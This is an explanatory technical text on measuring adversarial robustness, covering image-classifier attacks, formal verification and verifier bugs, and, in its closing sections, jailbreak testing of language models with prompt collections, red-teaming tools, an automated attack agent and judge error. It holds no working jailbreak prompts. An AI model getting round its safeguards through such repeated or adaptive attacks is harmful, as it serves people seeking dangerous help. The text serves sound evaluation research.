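The average distance equals the area under the robustness curve. A network's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier, which gives 79% for A and 63% for B. The ranking does not require choosing a single budget.

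Both frontiers depend on which networks and attacks are in the pool. If a third network withstood changes of up to 12/255 on image 2, A's score would fall to 68% even though A had not changed. A new attack could lower any network's curve. As Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, all the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a network that masks its gradients can score too high.

A tester can sometimes save queries when comparing two defenses. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defense's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one, because more queries can only lower its curve. This settles the comparison only for the attacks in the pool. The older defense's curve is also an upper limit, so an attack from outside the pool could still reverse the order.

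### A different norm

A perfect l-infinity score at 8/255 also gives a guarantee under l2, but only for changes with an l2 size of at most 8/255, about one sixteenth of the standard l2 budget of 0.5. Such changes move no value by more than 8/255, so they are within the l-infinity limit.

Scionis and colleagues limited the l1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, to 12 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can then move 12 of an image's 3,072 values across their whole range. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 doesn't allow changes that large, but it allows small changes to every value, which can add up to an l1 norm of about 96. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four of their CIFAR-10 networks after 12,000 queries.

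| Developers | Norm used in adversarial training | l1, budget 12 | l2, budget 0.5 | l-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | l-infinity | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Rade and colleagues | l2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | l1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| Maini and colleagues | all three | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |

Over the whole curve, Gowal and colleagues' network ranks first of 20 under l-infinity but 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. If an attacker can choose any of the three norms for each image, the network's robust accuracy is at most 7.8%, and probably a little lower, because attacks under different norms can succeed on different images.

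Training against all three norms did not solve the problem. Maini and colleagues' network was trained that way, and Rade and colleagues' network, trained only on l2, beats it in every column, though the two networks also differ in other ways. On ImageNet, however, three networks by Singh and colleagues rank near the top under l1, l2, l-infinity and l0, which counts the changed values.

### Warps, colours and weather

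Norms are a poor measure of some changes that people hardly notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes a value on the border between a black area and a white one by 255/255, about 32 times the usual budget. A sticker over a 5-by-5 corner of a CIFAR-10 image changes up to 75 values by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier attacks that rotated images, put patches on stop signs, or used altered eyeglass frames against face recognition.

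*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network. Three types limit the change to the image by its l1, l2 or l-infinity norm. Of the other six, two alter the image's JPEG-compressed form, and the rest shift its colours, move its pixels slightly, warp it elastically, or limit the change by a measure of how different two images look to people.

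Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each network *h* with a reference network trained against the attack in question:

$$\text{average score}=100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{worst-case score}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Here *P* runs over the 180 attacks, acc(*h*, *P*) is the network's accuracy under attack *P*, and acc\*(*P*) is the reference network's accuracy under the same attack. Suppose a network scores 60%, 40% and 2% on three attacks, and the reference networks score 60%, 50% and 40%. As percentages, the ratios are 100, 80 and 5, so the average score is about 62 and the worst-case score is 5.

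The best average score was 67.76. A different network had the best worst-case score, 3.30. Since a reference network can't exceed 100% accuracy, a score of 3.30 means that under at least one attack the network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The worst-case score is the minimum over all 20 strengths, so a single very strong setting can determine it. But it considers only one attack at a time, and an attacker who could pick the best attack for each image would do at least as well.

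Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Even the best network averaged only 38.48 on elastic warps. Some common improvements raised the average score but not the worst-case score. In separate experiments, adding a million synthetic training images left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training lowered it, because the networks became weaker against elastic warps.

Kang and colleagues had found a similar problem with attacks that the developer did not train against. They created attacks that draw fog or snow over an image, using the gradient of the network's loss to adjust settings such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

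They trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, each adversarially trained against one of eight attacks. The table shows how the results changed as they raised the l-infinity budget in training. Both robustness scores compare a network's performance, over six attack strengths, with the best that adversarial training achieved against the same attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: l1, elastic warps, JPEG, fog, snow and patterned noise.

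| Training budget | Ordinary accuracy, % | l-infinity score | Score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small l-infinity changes tripled the average score on the other six attacks. When the training budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the l-infinity score went up but the average score on the other attacks fell. A developer who tested only l-infinity would therefore have chosen the network that did worse on average against the other six. Lower accuracy on unmodified inputs may explain part of the fall. A network trained against l2 alone scored 50.7 on the six attacks, and one trained against both l2 and l-infinity scored only 50.9.

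In a 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and used eight of them to test networks on the full ImageNet. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a network without adversarial training, scored 0.0% under l-infinity at 4/255 but averaged 19.2% on the eight attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, an older and smaller design, scored 38.9% under l-infinity but averaged 10.0% on the eight attacks. An l-infinity score is therefore an unreliable guide to performance under other kinds of change, especially when comparing networks of different designs.

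Talluri describes continual robust training, a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that retrains a network as new attack types appear and is meant to preserve its resistance to the old ones. The method offers no guarantee against attack types that have not yet been included in the training.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about real attackers from norm-bounded, gradient-based attacks. The best-known example is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which points to "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to attack a real system.

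*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists three differences between research and practice. Real attackers face a whole system instead of a single model, they usually have only black-box access, and they don't have to keep their changes invisible. The first two make real attacks harder than the tested ones, but the third makes them easier, so a score from a norm-bounded test can overstate or understate the actual risk.

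*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE. In some cases the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and in others academics had carried it out without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. The paper considers most defenses against gradient attacks too burdensome for what they achieve, because outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or freely query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another.

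These are good reasons to spend less on defenses where attackers have easier options, but weaker reasons to ignore the test results. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. Testers use gradients to find weaknesses quickly, but the weaknesses exist whether or not an attacker uses gradients. Failing to identify a gradient-based attacker doesn't show that there are none, just as a failed attack doesn't show that a model has no weaknesses, and successful attackers have every reason to stay hidden. Gradient-based attacks also require less skill now that language-model agents can write them, although the agents still need access to the model or a good substitute.

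Another reply is that a network must be robust to small-norm perturbations to be robust in general. This depends on what the attacker can do. Dai and colleagues note that known attacks remain available to an attacker who also has new ones. A network that fails on small pixel changes fails against any attacker who can make them, and adding fog or rotation to the threat model cannot raise its score. But Kaufmann and colleagues explicitly deny that norm robustness is necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks, and the results for ConvNeXt-V2-large support their view. If an attacker can affect a camera's images only by putting stickers on objects, a score at 8/255 is neither a lower nor an upper limit on robust accuracy.

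Norm-bounded robustness can also be defended as a clean research problem, because the budget defines exactly which changes count. Anyone can check a claimed failure and compare two defenses on equal terms. Developers overestimated their defenses for years even on this simplified problem, which suggests that claims about vaguer threat models deserve more suspicion. On this view, a leaderboard score measures progress on the research problem, and anyone deploying the network still has to write down what their own attackers can change and test the network against those changes.

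## What formal verification adds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the network's answer on an image, which a failed attack can't provide. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, has found one. An image without a certificate may still be robust, since the verifier may have missed a proof. Certified accuracy can therefore be lower than true robust accuracy but not higher:

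$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses attack results as an upper limit on what a more thorough verifier could certify.

The two limits on robust accuracy can be close together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a CIFAR-10 network that the verifier α,β-CROWN checked on all 10,000 test images at 8/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified 35.49% and ran out of time on 1.34%. If the network misclassified each of the other images or the verifier found an adversarial example for it, true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

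### Interval bounds

The simplest proofs use interval arithmetic. Take a toy network with a single input *x*, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1. Let *m* be the score of the correct label minus the score of its rival, so that the answer is correct wherever *m* is positive:

$$m(x)=0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2).$$

The verifier works out the range of each part in turn. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. Since *x* − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8, the second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.8. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin is always positive.

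The bound of −0.3 isn't an adversarial example either, because no input produces it. The first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires *x* ≤ 0, while the second would have to output 0.8, which requires *x* = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both outputs depend on the same input. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

Gradient masking can't cause a false pass with this method. In the earlier rounding example, where PGD got stuck, the allowed inputs (0.42 to 0.58) round to values in the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Some values in that interval make the model answer B, so the verifier would issue no certificate.

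### Branch and bound

Splitting the input range gives better bounds. The second ReLU in the toy network switches on at *x* = 0.2, so the verifier can treat the two sides separately:

- From −1 to 0.2, the second ReLU outputs 0. The margin is 0.5 + ReLU(*x*), which is at least 0.5.
- From 0.2 to 1, both ReLUs are on and the network is linear. The margin is 0.5 + *x* − (*x* − 0.2) = 0.7.

Both minimums are positive and the two pieces cover every allowed input, so this is a proof. Treating the upper piece as linear is necessary because plain intervals there would still give a lower bound of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.1.

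The general method is branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound isn't positive, it splits the region, or splits on whether one ReLU is on or off, and computes a bound for each piece. A piece needs no further work once its bound is positive. If the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, that input is an adversarial example and the verifier can stop. The problem is NP-complete, and every undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces, so verifiers run with a time limit.

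Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. α,β-CROWN uses straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. In the toy network, ReLU(*x* − 0.2) is never above 0.4*x* + 0.4, and ReLU(*x*) is never below α*x* for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$m(x)\;\ge\;0.5+\alpha x-(0.4x+0.4)\;=\;0.1+(\alpha-0.4)\,x.$$

With α = 0, the minimum is −0.3 again. With α = 0.4, the *x* term disappears and the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, which proves robustness without any split. The real program adjusts many such slopes by gradient ascent, so it uses gradients to find proofs much as an attack uses them to find failures.

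The competition results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. One entry, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then computes straight-line bounds, but never splits. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, against 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples, but the simple bounds gave only 27% as many proofs. (SuperSimple has results for 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN for 24, which accounts for some of the difference.)

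### Certified accuracy beside attack results

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks, all trained with certified training. This method adds interval bounds to the training loss to make proofs easier to find. In the table, the upper limit is certified accuracy plus the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | Upper limit, % |
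|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 32.36 |

These results do not establish which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could overtake it if most of its 1,433 undecided images turned out to be robust. Those images alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

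*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports similar results, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 35.84% at a budget of 8/255 and 65.08% at 2/255. It reaches 93.98% at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST's handwritten digits, which are much easier.

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% at 8/255 is about twice the best of these certified figures. The figures belong to different networks, so the gap doesn't show that attacks overstate robustness by a factor of two. Certified training makes proofs easier but greatly lowers accuracy. At the 8/255 setting, the network in the 2026 distillation paper gets only 53.69% of unaltered images right, against 93.68% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The standard 8/255 network in the table has a true robust accuracy of at most 36.83%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is probably far more robust than that, given how well adversarial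 training has held up against attacks, but nobody has proved it.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organizers run all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, did on five of the benchmarks.

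| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues used the collision-avoidance networks to test Reluplex. Some of the verification problems on these networks originally took days, and a few never finished. Three of the 2026 verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

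The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. It failed to solve 77 of the 200 vision-transformer problems, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller and the budget was only 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organizers of several benchmarks removed the easy problems in advance, so the shares in the table are not certified accuracies.

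### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any network because it needs only the network's outputs. It turns the network into a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also changes only slightly, so the vote can't change much.

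In 2019, Cohen and colleagues worked out how far the image can move before the winning label could change. For noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified l2 radius as

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the most common label has a probability of at least 0.99, so no other label can exceed 0.01. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.326, $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

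The tester has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude that the label's probability is at least 0.99, with a 0.1% chance of error. At that rate, a test of 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. The tester knows this chance of error, unlike the chance that an attack misses an adversarial example, because the tester chooses the noise.

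The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network without the vote has no guarantee. The vote also requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, although these runs can happen in parallel. And the network has to recognise images under noise whose standard deviation is half the range of a pixel value, which generally reduces accuracy.

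On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 1.16 covers l-infinity changes only up to about 5.3/255, so it would not support a claim at 8/255, even though it is more than twice RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5.

### Lipschitz networks and the CLEVER score

Developers can also get an l2 certificate by limiting how steeply the network's scores can change. Suppose a developer builds a network whose margin can fall by at most 4 for each unit of distance. If the margin on an image is 2, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Researchers call the limit of 4 a Lipschitz constant. The certificate requires only one run of the network and has no sampling error, but Cullen and colleagues note that the certified distances are often smaller than with randomized smoothing.

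These networks are getting larger. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the method to billions of parameters and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 8% higher than earlier work at a radius of 1 and 3% higher at 36/255. Doubling the training set also adds about 5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

The CLEVER score, which a team at IBM and MIT presented in 2018, applies the same division to ordinary networks, for which nobody has proved a useful limit on the slope. The method samples points around the image in batches, computes the gradient of the margin at each point, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the region. A margin of 2 and an estimated maximum slope of 4 give a score of 0.5. The method doesn't require running an attack and works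 on networks too large for a verifier.

Goodfellow objected in the same year that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be one. If the samples miss a narrow region where the margin falls steeply, the score is too high. He showed that gradient masking can cause this error. In the rounding example, every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER would rate the input as safe throughout the sampled region, although 0.56 gets a wrong answer. BPDA could supply a usable gradient for the rounding step, but the tester would first have to notice the problem, and the result would still be an estimate. CLEVER therefore shares the main weakness of attacks, and a high score cannot replace a certificate.

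### When a proof is wrong

A bug in a verifier can produce a false certificate. Such an error is hard to notice because the right answer is usually unknown, and a failed attack doesn't show that the certificate is correct.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers everywhere around them. During training, they kept the wrong label's lead at those points small and trained each network against the attacks from the last 300 rounds. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found. In the two networks examined more closely, the counterexamples lay less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly. A tester who relied on AutoAttack would have wrongly passed all 206 cases.

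Three verifiers reported proofs for some of these cases. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did so on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace blocks of values with their averages. Both programs used the same library, which assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. The blocks in these networks do overlap, so the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Two verifiers that agree may thus share a faulty component, just as two attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported false proofs for 90% of the cases on one vision transformer and for all of them on another. Zhou and colleagues could not establish the cause.

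Marabou had also reported a perfect score on the vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, but that score later turned out to be wrong. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on that benchmark, while the next best verifier reported 123. ACT may use a better method, but its score on this benchmark can't confirm that. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find adversarial examples, so hardly any of the remaining problems would expose a false proof. ACT did not enter the competition's version of SoundnessBench.

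Across the main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case, and NeuralSAT had 94. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results in ways that depend on the software and the order of operations. If the proven margin is tiny, the network could still give a different answer when it runs. Under the 2026 rules, which allow for this, a counterexample whose output is within 0.0001 of violating the property earns full points but can't overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation is also rounded, so borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation. As a long-term goal, they want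 verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certified does not mean secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can create a false sense of security even when the proofs are correct. A certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given radius, not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every image "cat" would get a certificate for every image at any radius. This does no harm in a test, because the tester knows the labels and counts only correct answers. A deployed system has no labels, and an attacker may already have altered the image it receives. The network can then give the wrong answer with a valid certificate for the altered image.

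They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would achieve little against a white-box attacker, since anyone with the parameters can compute the certificates too.

The most important limit of a certificate is its threat model. An l2 certificate may not cover an l-infinity attack of the relevant size, and neither an l2 nor an l-infinity certificate covers a rotated image. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee improves security, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections. They offer no measurements to support this prediction. Their concern is a reason to state the norm, the radius and the certified model next to every certified figure, but not to give up certificates.

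The competition's sentence-classification benchmark shows how narrow a correct proof can be. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. Verifiers had to prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Each proof covers only the small network and the box. If someone rewords the sentence in a way the designers didn't try, its numbers may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

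## Testing language models with fixed prompt collections

Rewording is also the main way to attack a chatbot. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. An attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt (the text sent to the model) that gets a harmful answer anyway. The easiest way to test for jailbreaks is to send the same collection of known prompts to every model and count the harmful answers.

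Much of the reasoning about image classifiers also applies to language models. A harmful answer proves that the model can produce one, but a refusal shows only that the prompt failed on that attempt. If no prompt works, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the success rate, but only for prompts chosen in the same way. Fixed attacks also miss failures that adaptive attacks find. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on two leading 2026 models, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% for attacks that adapted to the models' replies.

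### What is different about text

Researchers have no agreed norm for measuring changes to text. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. Testers therefore can't set a limit like 8/255 on the size of a change and look for the worst case within it. They more often limit the attacker's effort, for example the number of attempts, so the closest equivalent to a robustness curve plots the success rate against the number of attempts.

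Failure is also harder to recognise, because whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgement. With thousands of responses to assess, testers usually leave this to another program, called a judge or scorer, which is often itself a language model. Measured robust accuracy could only be too high, but the result here can be wrong in either direction because a judge can also count harmless answers as failures.

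Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Each response is therefore one sample from a distribution, as with the randomized image defenses.

A list of prompts is a weaker test than a list of attack algorithms. An attack algorithm such as PGD computes new altered images for every network, so publishing the algorithm doesn't reveal the images. A fixed prompt is more like an adversarial image made for some other network. Developers can also train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident.

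### garak, PyRIT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Four widely used tools share the same basic design. The model responds to a set of prompts, a scorer labels each response, and the tool or the tester computes a success rate.

| Tool | Prompts | Scorer | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak (Nvidia) | "probes", each of which tests for one kind of weakness | "detectors", from simple text searches to trained classifiers | 0.17.0, September 2026 |
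| PyRIT (Microsoft) | datasets chosen by the tester, which "converters" can rewrite | chosen by the tester, often a language model | first released in February 2024 |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful text requests, with code for attack algorithms | a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained for this task | 2024 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with a store of earlier attack prompts | a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and fixed instructions | 2024 |

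Leon Derczynski released garak in 2023. It works like a vulnerability scanner. The tester points it at a model or a complete chat system, and it runs its probes and writes a report. The probes cover jailbreaks and other problems, such as leaked training data and invented software packages. PyRIT is more like a toolkit, with attacks, converters and scorers that the user assembles.

The benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench use fixed requests and a fixed scorer so that people can compare results. In HarmBench, each request states what the attacker wants, and an attack algorithm turns it into a prompt for a particular model. Running these algorithms again on the model being tested is a stronger test than reusing old prompts. JailbreakBench also includes harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

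The success rate depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests five times each, and the scorer flags 20 of the 500 responses. If the 20 come from eight different requests, the success rate is 4% per response and 8% per request.

Software can now also choose and run the attacks. *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (Help Net Security) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. One language model both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, because more heavily safeguarded models sometimes refused to help. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the 85% rate is weak evidence about leading models in 2026.

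### Small chances, many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in *K* = 1,000 attempts is $1-0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%. An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 347 attempts. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore be a serious problem for a public service that lets people keep trying.

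The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance, which is rarely true, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Each row of this table has an average success rate of 0.2% per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken after 1,000 attempts on each |
|---|---|
| 0.2% on every request | 86% |
| 2% on one request in ten, zero on the others | 10% |
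| 100% on one request in 500, zero on the others | 0.2% |

If repeated attempts at the same request are independent and their chance of success stays fixed, 86% is the most this average allows, and any variation in that chance between requests lowers the figure. A tester therefore can't determine from the average alone how often repeated attempts would succeed. Determining that requires repeating each request many times and recording the results for each one separately.

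In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. The earlier study had reported that the model answered 31% of them when asked once, without any jailbreak. When asked 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high, the model answered 83% at least once. If every request had a 31% chance of being answered each time, the model would have answered practically all of them at least once in 50 tries. The two studies used different judges and settings, but the gap between 83% and practically all is too large for equal chances to be plausible.

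Real attempts also depend on one another. A person who learns from each refusal may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the true figure can exceed 86%. A provider that blocks an account after several suspicious prompts lowers it. If someone turns the randomness off, repeating a prompt normally produces the same answer, so retrying doesn't help.

The attacker's skill also matters. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results from public contests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One set covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Of these attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. The 2.8% is an average over people with very different chances of success, so it poorly describes both those who succeeded at least once and those who never did.

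### How judge error shifts a low rate

Let α be the true share of harmful responses, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the success rate that a tester should expect to measure is

$$m=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful responses and about 30 of the 990 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate of 1%. About three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless, although the judge classifies about 97% of all responses correctly.

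If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 3.4%, so a large improvement looks small. Judge error matters more as models improve. The same judge would be adequate for a very vulnerable model, since it would report 46.5% at a true rate of 50%.

A tester who knows *t* and *f* can correct the result:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

With the numbers above, this recovers the true rate of 1%. But if *f* is really 3.5% rather than 3%, the same measurement implies a true rate of only 0.4%. To know *f* to within half a percentage point, the tester would need people to label about 4,500 harmless responses. When few responses are flagged, it is easier to have people read all the flagged ones. This removes the false alarms, so the remaining count is a lower limit on the number of harmful answers, the same kind of one-sided bound that the image tests give.

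Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Suppose a test records a model as broken on a request if the judge flags any one of its responses. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses independently, a model that gives 100 harmless responses to that request has a 95% chance of being recorded as broken.

### How reliable are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including HarmBench's own classifier, with human labels. The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses and hired workers labelled the rest. In a check of 90 of the assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether a response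 was harmful.

The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as both 53% and 57% on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier scored 45% on one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not solve the problem.

The study mainly shows that judges are bad at separating real successes from false alarms among responses that another judge has already flagged. This matters a great deal when the success rate is low, because most of the flagged responses may be false alarms. The people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so these numbers don't show that judges are useless on all responses. The people also counted a response as harmful if the model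 tried to help, even if its instructions would not work, and a judge built to look for usable instructions would disagree with those labels.

Of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful in this sample, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, by the paper's counts, so it was right about only 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for the two groups the wrong way round.) When the researchers corrected success rates for such errors, the ranking of the attacks changed. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

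Adding more judges has limited benefit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, much as several gradient attacks can all miss the same adversarial example. Using only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but it also limits the test to the harms that are easiest to recognise.

Franco also used several judges. A first scorer flagged possible successes, and five leading language models from different companies then reviewed 6,840 of the flagged attempts. The strictest model called 20.0% of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if four of the five called it harmful. Depending on the attack and the model tested, between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged attempts met this standard. A study that used only the first scorer could have overstated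 some success rates by a factor of six.

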